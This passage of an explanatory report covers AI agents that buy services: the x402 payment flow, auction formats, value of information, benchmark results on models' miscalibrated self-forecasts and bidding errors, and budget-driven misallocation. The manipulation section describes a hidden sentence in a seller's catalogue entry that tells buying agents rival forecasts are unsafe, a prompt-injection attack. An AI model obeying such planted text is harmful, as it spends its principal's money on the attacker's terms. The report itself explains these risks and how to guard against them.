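# AI agents as buyers of information, attention and human expertise: market risks and safeguards

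## How an AI agent buys something

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can take actions such as searching the web, running code or spending money. Some agents now have a digital wallet or a line of credit, which they use to buy data, computing time, advertising space or an hour of a specialist's work. The person or organisation an agent buys for is its principal. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies the term to both a consumer with a shopping assistant and a business whose agents deal with customers. The main difference from ordinary online shopping is that the principal approves a task, and perhaps a budget, but not each purchase.

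Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* splits an agent's autonomy, which is a matter of degree, into eight functions. Two of them, decision-making and execution, bear directly on spending. In decision-making, an agent with little autonomy refers a choice between cost and speed to a human, while one with more autonomy commits money to the better prospect without asking. In execution, agents range from those that draft an email for a human to send to those that trade and send emails themselves until the task is complete. An assistant that fills a basket and waits for a click has little autonomy in execution, however well it chose the goods. An agent that buys on its own needs considerable autonomy in both functions.

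Ordinary payment systems are designed for a human at the checkout. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes how card networks have begun to adapt. Mastercard Agent Pay, for example, lets an agent pay with a substitute card credential within limits that the principal has delegated. Each payment still needs its own card authorisation, which is a poor fit for tasks that involve many tiny payments, according to the survey.

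### One purchase from start to finish

The protocol x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, is designed for those tiny payments. It is named after the status code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the set of rules by which browsers and web servers exchange pages. HTTP has long reserved the code, but almost nobody found a use for it. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new body with 40 members, including Google, Visa and Mastercard, had taken over the standard, which now covers cards as well as digital currency. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) reports at least two rival standards for payments between machines.

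Suppose a farm cooperative has an agent that decides each morning whether to irrigate. One day the free forecast is too coarse, and the agent needs to find a seller of hourly forecasts. It can search the x402 Bazaar, a machine-readable catalogue of paid services, by describing what it wants. According to the x402 Foundation's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, the catalogue is at an early stage, closer to the old Yahoo directory than to Google.

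The agent then sends the seller's server an ordinary request for the forecast. The server replies with code 402 and its terms. A sample reply for weather data in the x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes* lists a price, a payment address, the payment networks the seller accepts and a time limit of 60 seconds. The price is a tenth of a cent, expressed as 1,000 of the smallest units of USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar.

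The next step is authorisation. The agent's software compares the quote with any limits the principal has set, which may include a signed mandate stating what the agent may buy. If the quote passes, the agent signs a transfer with the cryptographic key to its wallet. According to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, the signature covers a single transfer of a specific amount and gives the seller no standing permission to take more. But it does not show that the purchase made sense, because an agent that has misread its task or been tricked still produces a valid signature. Zhang and colleagues list such misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems of the field.

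Payment and delivery happen in alternating steps, which Coinbase's *How it works* describes. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The server forwards the payment to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks whether it matches the terms. If it does, the server prepares the forecast and then has the facilitator settle the payment, or complete the transfer of money, by submitting it to a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and waiting for confirmation. The server then releases the forecast. The facilitator only checks and submits what the buyer has signed and never holds the money, as the x402 Foundation's *Facilitator* explains.

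This order divides the risk between the two sides. If the payment fails at settlement, the seller has done the work for nothing, although it can still withhold the result. The buyer is in a worse position because it pays before it sees what it bought. *A402* (2026), which proposes a replacement, objects that x402 does not bind the payment to the performance of the service. The cooperative therefore pays as much for a stale or empty forecast as for a good one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes one remedy, escrow, in which the buyer pays into a shared contract on the blockchain and the contract releases the money after the seller's work is done and evaluated. Escrow makes sense for a substantial job, but evaluating a forecast that sells for a tenth of a cent would probably cost more than the forecast itself.

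Finally, the server attaches a receipt with the settlement details to the data, as Coinbase's *How x402 Works* specifies, and the blockchain keeps a public entry with the sender, the recipient and the amount. Neither record gives the reason for the purchase or shows whether the forecast was accurate. The blockchain entry also doesn't identify who controls the two wallets. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why the 137 million x402 payments they counted on one blockchain are poor evidence of real demand.

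### Posted prices and auctions

The cooperative bought its forecast in a spot market, a market for immediate delivery at the current price. It paid a posted price, which the seller sets in advance and the buyer takes or leaves. x402 also lets a seller get approval for a maximum amount and charge only for actual use, or combine many small payments into a batch. Sellers have shown little interest in charging by use. Ling and colleagues found 259 services that advertised it, but 185 of them belonged to a single address that had never settled a payment. They describe fixed-price micropayments as the norm.

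Posted prices suit data such as forecasts, because a seller can make a copy for every buyer. They work less well for an hour on a particular machine, which only one buyer can have. Suppose the hour is worth $10 to one agent, $7 to another and $4 to a third. At a posted price of $6, the first two would both try to buy it, and it would go to whichever request arrived first, quite possibly the one from the agent that values it at $7. An auction would allocate the hour by comparing bids instead.

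In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, the bidder at 10 gets the hour and pays 10. In a second-price auction the same bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is 7.

Buyers bid differently under the two rules, so the seller does not necessarily lose 3 dollars by choosing the second-price form. A buyer that values the hour at 10 and pays 10 gains nothing, so in a first-price auction it has reason to bid less than its value, which is called shading. If it bids 8, it still wins and gains 2 dollars, but if it bids 6, it loses to the bidder at 7. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, write the shaded bid as *b* = *ξv*, where *v* is the buyer's value and *ξ* is a fraction below one. A winner gains (1 − *ξ*)*v*, so a lower *ξ* increases the gain from winning but reduces the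 chance of winning.

Under the second-price rule, a buyer gains nothing by shading its bid, because the price a winner pays never depends on its own bid. The economist William Vickrey explained this in 1961, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) restates it. If the buyer with a value of 10 bids 8, it still pays 7. If it bids 6, it loses an hour it would have bought for 7. Overbidding doesn't help either, since the buyer with a value of 7 could win by bidding 11 but would then pay 10 for an hour worth 7 to it. Each buyer does best to bid what the hour is worth to it, whatever the others do.

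An ascending auction produces much the same result through open bidding. The price rises, bidders drop out at 4 and at 7, and the remaining bidder pays about 7. This format suits an agent that has only a rough idea of what the hour is worth to its principal, because it can stay in while the price is low and ask for a firmer figure only if the price comes close to its estimate.

A double auction has several sellers as well as several buyers. If three sellers ask 3, 6 and 9 for equivalent hours, and the buyers bid 10, 7 and 4 as before, any price between 6 and 7 clears the market. The two higher bidders trade with the two cheaper sellers, and the others don't trade. Honest bidding is harder to secure here, because buyers can gain by bidding below their true value and sellers by asking above theirs. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller each know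 only their own value, and the possible values overlap, no trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade, honest reports and voluntary participation without an outside subsidy.

The form of sale depends on what the agent is buying. Data and software services mostly have posted prices. Advertising is sold through automated auctions, and *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) notes that first-price rules have spread in display advertising. Buyers of human work often post a bounty, a reward for whoever completes the task, and platforms for hiring people now let agents post bounties.

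Auctions in which general-purpose agents bid against one another remain mostly proposals and simulations. Aldridge observes that agents have open standards for reaching a service, paying for it and proving who they are, but none for deciding who gets a resource when many agents want it. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests language models in simulated auctions. *Agora* (2026) proposes an auction that assigns tasks among models, although each "bid" is actually a score, calculated as a model's calibrated confidence that it can do the task minus a penalty for expense and delay. Gemp and colleagues come closer to a market. In their simulations, each agent buys a half-finished task from the previous agent, works on it and sells it on, which passes the reward for the finished task back along the chain. The chain broke down where a step had only one possible buyer, because that buyer could bid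 next to nothing. It held up when several dissimilar agents competed, and the agents made a profit. Even then, the language models only worked on the tasks, and small networks trained for the purpose set the bids.

### Earlier computational markets

The idea of letting programs trade is much older than language models. An early scheme used a "futures market", run by hand, to share out time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one user at a time. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler described agoric open systems, which they named after the Greek *agora*, or marketplace. In *Markets and Computation* they imagined machine owners charging programs for storage and processor time. Programs would pass the cost on to whatever they served, perhaps with a royalty added, until the final user paid for everything. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, proposed auctioning each slice of processor time.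 *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a working market of this kind on a network of office workstations. The owner of an idle machine auctioned its next slice of time, programs submitted sealed bids, and the winner paid the second-highest bid for sole use of the machine. The designers concluded that pricing could manage a real network, but they also raised a concern that still applies. Programs decide far faster than people and may be less varied in how they decide, and either trait could make a market unstable.

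### What economists expect from agent-run trade

Miller and Drexler noted that for a small enough transaction, even the simplest accounting costs more than the trade is worth. Economists call these overheads transaction costs, and their fall is the main reason to expect gains from agents that buy. Shahidi and colleagues list the work involved as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance, all of which an agent might do at very little cost. An agent can collect dozens of quotes at once and monitor a supplier for longer than a human would have the patience to. Buyers would make some purchases they would otherwise not have bothered with, such as the cooperative's forecast. Firms might also buy in more of what they now do themselves, since avoiding transaction costs is one reason firms exist. These are theoretical predictions, and Shahidi and colleagues also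 expect new frictions, such as congestion when agents flood sellers with enquiries. They leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

Agents will sometimes misread what their principals want. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to move the market and the errors are independent and average out to zero. If many agents err in the same direction, or a third party steers them, prices no longer reliably reflect what people want.

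### Misallocation, manipulation and undue influence

Misallocation occurs when a resource goes to a use worth less than another available use. Suppose that a hospital could use the machine hour from the auction to plan ambulance routes, which would be worth 500 dollars, but its agent can spend only 5 dollars. An advertiser's agent bids 10 dollars and wins without cheating. The auction compared ability to pay, the most that each agent could spend, when it should have compared willingness to pay, the most that each principal would have given if money were no obstacle.

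Manipulation means deliberately distorting what buyers or sellers know, or how the market sets prices, to change who trades or on what terms. For example, a weather service might tell AI agents, in a sentence hidden in its catalogue entry, that all rival forecasts are unsafe. The cooperative's agent might then pay ten times the going rate.

Undue influence is power over other people's choices out of proportion to any legitimate stake or authority. For example, a property developer's agent might buy most of the local advertising space in the month before a planning vote and hire every available traffic consultant. Even if every seller is happy with the price and every advertisement is true, the voters hear one side. How much influence an agent can gain this way depends on more than its abilities. Donnat argues that even an agent that plans well and directs other agents poses a limited risk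 of concentrating power if its access to payment systems, digital platforms and large amounts of computing is restricted.

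## How agents decide what to bid

Before an agent can bid, it has to work out how much the item would add to its principal's task. For a dataset, a report or a specialist's answer, this is the value of information, which is the expected payoff of the best action with the information minus the expected payoff of the best action without it. *ToolGate* (2026), which trains agents to skip unhelpful tool calls, traces the concept to a 1966 paper by Howard. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) formalizes the idea that information is valuable because the buyer can fit its action to what it learns. Even an accurate report is therefore worth nothing if it could not change the decision.

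Suppose a project costs 50 and pays 100 with probability 0.4, and otherwise pays nothing. Going ahead without more information would lose 10 on average (0.4 × 100 − 50), so a sensible agent declines and gets 0. Suppose a seller then offers a report that reveals for certain whether the project will succeed. With the report, the agent goes ahead only if the project will succeed, which gives it a 40% chance of making a profit of 50. Its expected payoff is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the report is worth 20.

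An agent that believes the probability is 0.5 expects the project to break even, so it values both going ahead and declining at 0, and the report at 0.5 × 50 = 25. If it bids 25 in a second-price auction against a rival bid of 22, it wins and pays 22 for a report that is actually worth 20. On average, it ends up 2 worse off than if it had declined the project without buying the report, even though 25 was the right bid given its beliefs.

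A bigger error in an agent's estimate of the probability of success, *p*, can lower its bid. The perfect report in this example is worth 50 times *p* or 50 times 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Its value peaks when *p* is 0.5, where the agent is indifferent between going ahead and not, and falls as the agent becomes surer either way. An agent that wrongly puts the probability at 0.9 would bid only 5, because it thinks the report is unlikely to change its decision to go ahead. It would probably lose the auction, start the project and lose 10 on average. The report was actually worth 30 to this agent, the gain of 20 plus the avoided loss of 10.

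*Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the value of a report that, like most, is sometimes wrong. By this formula, a report on the same project that is right 80% of the time is worth 10. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favorable result raises the probability only from 0.4 to 0.5, where the project breaks even. The agent must therefore also estimate the seller's accuracy, often without being able to inspect the report before paying.

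These quantities are hard to observe in practice. An agent that buys a report never sees how the task would have gone without it, so *ToolGate* has to train on a proxy for the value of a call. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the principle to a simpler purchase, the user's attention. Their agents asked a clarifying question only when the expected gain outweighed the burden on the user. This rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. *Paying to Know* (2026) points out that buying data is harder, because every source has its own price and the agent commits the money before it sees the answer.

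### When the true value is the best bid

As the machine-hour example showed, a bidder in a second-price auction does best to bid its true value, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Economists call this a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the rivals do. The result takes the agent's value as given, so bidding this way does not protect an agent that has estimated its value badly. It also assumes that the agent can afford to bid its value, which a spending cap may prevent, and that the bidders are not colluding.

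A first-price auction has no dominant strategy, because the best bid depends on what the rivals bid. In the textbook case, every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely, and each of *n* bidders does best by bidding (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value if the others do the same. With three bidders, each bids two-thirds of its value.

### Forecasting success and cost

An item's value to an agent depends on how well the agent will use it. A dataset adds little to a task that the agent will fail anyway. Agents that sell their work must also forecast their own performance, and *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) measures how well they do so.

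They gave six language models 93 software tasks, each a real bug report with tests to check the fix. Before starting, each model had to forecast its probability of success in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. Tokens are the chunks of text by which providers charge for a model. Fradkin and Krishnan then turned each forecast into an asking price:

*b* = (*c* + 2(1 − *p*)) / *p*

Here *c* is the forecast cost in dollars, *p* is the stated probability of success and 2 is the penalty for failure, also in dollars. A model paid *b* only if it succeeds expects to break even. Each simulated auction had one model and a secret maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1. The model got the job if its asking price was below the maximum. As in other second-price auctions, the model's asking price did not set the payment, so an honest price was the best strategy.

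| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
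| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions. The formula explains the difference: at each model's average stated probability, Gemini needed only about 15 cents to cover the risk of the penalty, while GPT-5.2 needed about $1.16, more than it could earn in any of the auctions. Overconfidence happened to be profitable here because every model could do most of the tasks.

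The forecasts for individual tasks were also poor. Only the two Claude models did better than a forecaster that gives the same average success rate for every task. All six models underestimated their token use. Gemini did so by the most, forecasting an average of 1,801 tokens but using 55,969.

Fradkin and Krishnan prove that if each agent knew whether it could do a given task, an auction would pick the cheapest capable agent and do at least as well as any fixed assignment. In their trial of a live market, the models fell far short of that self-knowledge. When all six models bid for 50 tasks, the market solved 29, against 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone in the same set-up. A repeat of the market solved only 23, and 27 were solved when a single model assigned the tasks directly. Because the two identical market runs differed by six tasks, the trial can't rank these methods. Fradkin and Krishnan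 attribute the weaker repeat mainly to Gemini, whose confident bids crowded out better-suited models.

Giving each model a short summary of its past success rate and its usual over- or underconfidence cut the average calibration error of their forecasts from 0.107 to 0.062. Average profit barely changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. Fradkin and Krishnan therefore propose that the auctioneer weight each bid by the bidder's track record, much as search engines weight advertisers' bids by relevance. The weight would combine the accuracy of an agent's past forecasts, its reputation on similar tasks and, where checking is possible, how often an independent verifier accepted its work. A cheap but unreliable agent could then lose to a more expensive one that forecasts well.

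On harder tasks, agents can make the more dangerous error of overestimating their chance of success and bidding too low. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 harder programming tasks. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. It was slightly less confident in *MarketBench*, where it succeeded on 81%. Under the *MarketBench* formula, an agent like this would take almost any job for about 2 cents plus its computing costs. If each failure cost $2, it would lose roughly $1.45 per job.

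The other two models were overconfident even when they reviewed finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its solutions a 73% chance of being correct when 35% were, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% when 27% were. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced the problem. Across the three models, the share of failed tasks that the reviewer confidently judged correct fell from 72% to 45%. Such a review could help a principal decide whether to pay for finished work, but an agent that has to bid before it starts can't use it. A more recent study, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), also finds that agents overestimate their scores on average, and that giving them more information reduces the error.

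### Language models as bidders

An agent that knows exactly what an item is worth can still bid the wrong amount. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested this in simulated auctions, mostly with three bidders, all running on the same model. In private-value auctions, each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, and this value differs between bidders. In common-value auctions, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a rough estimate. The table shows how far bids were, on average, from the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of a typical best bid. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from summary statistics of older laboratory experiments, so small differences mean little.

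| Auction | Humans | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, private value | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| First-price, private value | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 30.9 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 32.3 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 53.7 |

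GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini bid less well in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when given its own value for the item. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made large bidding errors in every setting.

AI agents often err in a different direction from people. In one laboratory experiment on second-price auctions, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below. When the models' bids missed their value by more than 2%, GPT-4o's were too low 81% of the time and Gemini's always were, while Claude's were mostly too high. People in these auctions therefore tend to pay too much, while most of the models tend to miss purchases they should have made. In first-price auctions, people and all three models mostly did not bid far enough below their values.

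Models' choices also vary less than people's. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had three models act as sellers who set a minimum price in a second-price auction. The standard deviation of the models' prices was between 7.6 and 11.7, compared with 23.2 for human subjects, although average profits were similar. This is relevant to Hadfield and Koh's point that prices remain informative only if buyers' errors are independent and cancel out. If most agents in a market run on a model that bids low, their errors won't cancel.

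One model's bidding is a poor guide to another's. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two Llama models in an auction where honest bidding was the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in one. The item still went to the right bidder every time, so bidding errors do not always cause misallocation.

Some bidding errors happen after a model has done the calculation correctly. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* gave six small open models a value *v* and a menu of bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. The models had to pick the bid *b* with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times (*v* − *b*). A calculator can solve this exactly. Most of the models rarely got the arithmetic wrong, but they often wrote down the best option's profit and then chose another option, usually the highest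 bid on the menu. When reasoning was cut off at 768 tokens, wrong answers on the eBay-based tasks cost 7–17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned.

Longer reasoning fixed most of this. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models recovered 91–100% of the calculator's advantage over answering without reasoning. The extra tokens cost about a cent or less per decision. An operator can also run an automatic check that flags a bid when it doesn't match the model's own written figures and substitutes the calculator's choice. At the 768-token limit, the check raised the share recovered on the eBay-based tasks from 42–85% to 84–100%.

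### Changes that reduce bidding errors

The same auction can be easier or harder for a model depending on how it has to respond. *Engineering Simplicity* compared sealed second-price bids with an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises in steps and the agent only decides whether to stay or leave. In both formats the agent should be willing to pay up to its value, but the clock makes this easier to see. The agent can safely stay while the price is below its value and leave once the price reaches it, without thinking through what its rivals might do.

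The experiment drew values between $0 and $49. In sealed auctions, all four models bid below value on average. With the clock, the average gap shrank from $0.50 to $0.10 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from $1.60 to $1.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o and from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Shah and colleagues found a similar gain for GPT-4o, whose error fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to 0.8% with the clock. For people, error fell from 9.3% to 3.5%.

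A platform that can't change its auction format can still explain the rules differently. *Engineering Simplicity* tested twenty changes to the prompt for sealed second-price auctions. The most effective one described the two possible outcomes, winning and paying the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing, and explained that the bid decides only which one occurs. It cut the average bidding error, whether too high or too low, from $3.20 to $1.29. Simply stating that the bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays, cut the error to $1.95. Both reductions are statistically significant as planned comparisons but fall just short of significance after correcting for all twenty tests.

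Prompting models to think more was less reliable. Asking them to consider the worst case had no clear effect on their bids. Asking them to predict what others would bid raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised the error from $3.20 to $4.71. When Shah and colleagues showed GPT-4o the results of earlier rounds, it was no more accurate at the end of 15 rounds than at the start.

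The models' written plans suggest why they made these errors. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o's plans included bidding below value 66% of the time for first-price auctions and 68% of the time for second-price auctions, so it seems to have used the same rule of thumb for both.

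Stronger models mostly avoid this mistake, but some can still make it when the auction is described in an unfamiliar way. *Engineering Simplicity* also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average error was 3 cents under the standard description. One alternative wording described the same second-price rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5 often mistook this for a first-price auction and correctly calculated the best bid for that format, which raised its average error to $8.70. Gemini's error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT models were unaffected. Operators should therefore test an agent on the exact wording a marketplace uses.

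Closing rules also affect when agents bid. In an eBay-style simulation by Shah and colleagues, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, but in only 2 of 30 auctions where the rules extended bidding after a late bid. People also bid late more often on eBay, which had fixed endings, than on Amazon's early auction site, which extended them.

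### The winner's curse

Sometimes an item is worth the same to every bidder, but none of them knows how much. An exclusive dataset that each agent plans to resell is one example. Some agents will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it, and the highest estimate, which tends to win, is probably too high. A bidder that ignores this will overpay on average, a problem known as the winner's curse.

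In a 1997 experiment by Avery and Kagel, which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-analyses, two people bid on an item worth the sum of two numbers between 1 and 4, and each saw only one of the numbers. Suppose the numbers are 2 and 1.5, so the item is worth 3.5. A naive bidder assumes the unseen number is 2.5, its average, and adds that to their own. Two naive bidders would bid 4.5 and 4, and the winner would pay the lower bid, 4, and lose 0.5. Naive bidders overlook that someone who sees 2 wins only if the other number is below 2, in which case it averages 1.5. In equilibrium each person bids double their own number, so the bids are 4 and 3, and the winner pays 3 and gains 0.5. Inexperienced bidders in the experiment came much closer to the naive rule than to doubling.

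More competition makes the winner's curse worse. In a standard model, each estimate can be off by up to *ε* in either direction. The highest of *n* estimates exceeds the true value by (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) × *ε* on average, which is 0.6*ε* with four bidders and 0.75*ε* with seven. An agent should therefore lower its estimate more when it has more rivals.

GPT-4o did not lower its bids enough to avoid the winner's curse. In first-price auctions for items worth between $20 and $29, Shah and colleagues found that winners lost $2.54 on average with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and no winner made a profit with seven. People in a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin also lost more when there were more bidders, about $1.68 with four and $3.68 with seven, although the stakes were different. GPT-4o did better under second-price rules, where winners made $1.30 on average with four bidders but lost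 $2.83 with seven.

Better reasoning has not removed the problem. GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect in private-value auctions but was off by 15% in second-price common-value auctions and by 30% in first-price ones. A principal that hires the lowest-priced agent faces a related risk, because an agent that underestimates its chance of failure will ask for less.

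## How markets of agents misallocate resources

An auction can give a resource to the wrong buyer even when every agent knows what the resource is worth and bids honestly, because no agent can bid more than its budget. Suppose a toxicologist auctions an hour of her time. A hospital needs her advice on a poisoned patient. The advice is worth $1,000 to the hospital, but it has capped its agent's spending at $150. A marketing firm wants her to check an advertisement for a cleaning product. That is worth $300 to the firm, and its agent can spend up to $500, so the firm outbids the hospital.

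In a second-price auction, the hospital's agent bids its limit of $150 and the firm's agent bids its full value of $300. The firm wins and pays $150. The hour creates $300 of value when it could have created $1,000, a loss of $700.

A different auction format would not help the hospital. In an ascending auction, its agent would drop out at $150, and in a first-price auction, the firm would need to bid only slightly more than that. Resale would not help either, since the firm would want at least $300 for the hour and the hospital's agent could offer only $150. The hospital wins only if its agent's limit exceeds $300. If the hospital has more money but someone set the limit in its payment software too low, the agent could ask for an increase, provided a human answers before the auction closes. If $150 is all the hospital has, its agent cannot win the hour with any bidding strategy.

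### Liquid welfare

Economists usually judge an auction by its social welfare, the total value of what the bidders receive. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) restates the known result that when *n* bidders have limited budgets, no auction that makes honest bidding the best strategy can guarantee more than 1/*n* of the highest possible welfare. Giving the item to a random bidder for free achieves the same guarantee. The limit arises because a bidder that claims to value an item far above its budget can't back up the claim by paying more. In the toxicologist's case, tossing a coin would create $650 of value on average, more than twice as much as the auction. A coin toss would do worse than the auction whenever the richer bidder also had the better use.

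Dobzinski and Paes Leme therefore propose a different measure, liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to its budget:

liquid welfare = Σ min(*vᵢ*, *Bᵢ*)

Here *vᵢ* is the value to bidder *i* of what it receives and *Bᵢ* is its budget. The sum is also the most that a seller who knew every value and budget could collect. If the hospital gets the hour, liquid welfare is min(1,000, 150) = 150. If the firm gets it, liquid welfare is min(300, 500) = 300. By this measure, giving the hour to the firm is optimal, even though it wasted $700. A second-price auction for a single item always maximises liquid welfare when bidders cap their bids at their budgets.

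Suppose instead that the toxicologist could divide the hour and every minute were equally useful. The first nine minutes would be worth $150 to the hospital, and giving it more time would add nothing to liquid welfare. The optimal split would give nine minutes to the hospital and 51 to the firm.

The case for the measure is that it considers only the money available at the time of the sale. Dobzinski and Paes Leme think this makes sense in markets such as internet advertising, where buyers with more to spend keep the market healthy. They reject it for hospital beds and access to doctors, because they consider favouring people by ability to pay "morally repugnant" there. An hour of the toxicologist's time is clearly in the same category as access to doctors. Auction theorists still use the measure, as in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026), so a claim that an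 agent marketplace is efficient may mean only that it is efficient in this narrower sense.

Even when every buyer has enough money, misallocation can also occur if buyers bid below their true values by different amounts. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies agents that bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. In general, a first-price auction can guarantee only 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare. The guarantee approaches 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86%, as bidders' values become independent after accounting for shared factors. The loss shrinks towards zero when several bidders can do the job almost as well as the best one, because it then matters less who wins and competition keeps bids high.

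### Project Deal

A buyer with enough money can still do badly if its agent is worse at finding and negotiating deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. In interviews of under ten minutes, they told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their agents then listed goods, made offers and closed deals on Slack without human involvement, and the participants met only to hand over the goods.

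Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four. The real market was one of the two all-Opus markets, and its agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between models therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out, although the goods existed and participants gave their instructions expecting real trades.

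| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. The median price was $12, so the stronger model's advantage was about a fifth of a typical price, whether it was buying or selling. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and buyer.

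Participants did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People also could not make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain hard. After allowing for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set, these instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

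A higher price misallocates resources only if it stops worthwhile trades or sends goods to the wrong people; otherwise it just moves money from buyer to seller. Opus users completed more deals, but some of these may have come at the expense of Haiku users. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, including an average of 199 in each of the three that weren't real, with no obvious sign that weaker agents reduced trade overall. The experiment gives stronger evidence that unequal agents shift the gains from trade than that they reduce them.

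The pilot was also small. The participants were volunteers from one company who traded mostly cheap items with colleagues, using money the company provided. One asked for an agent that would come across as "nice and not a haggler". Both models came from the company that ran the test, and only 52 people finished the survey. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding promising trades. But the direction of the result agrees with *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which users of weaker agents lost money to stronger ones in simulated negotiations.

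*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to guarantee everyone a baseline service and to use credentials to match agents of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Matching by ability would shrink the market, because people with weaker agents could no longer buy what people with stronger agents sell.

### Who keeps the gains from personal assistants

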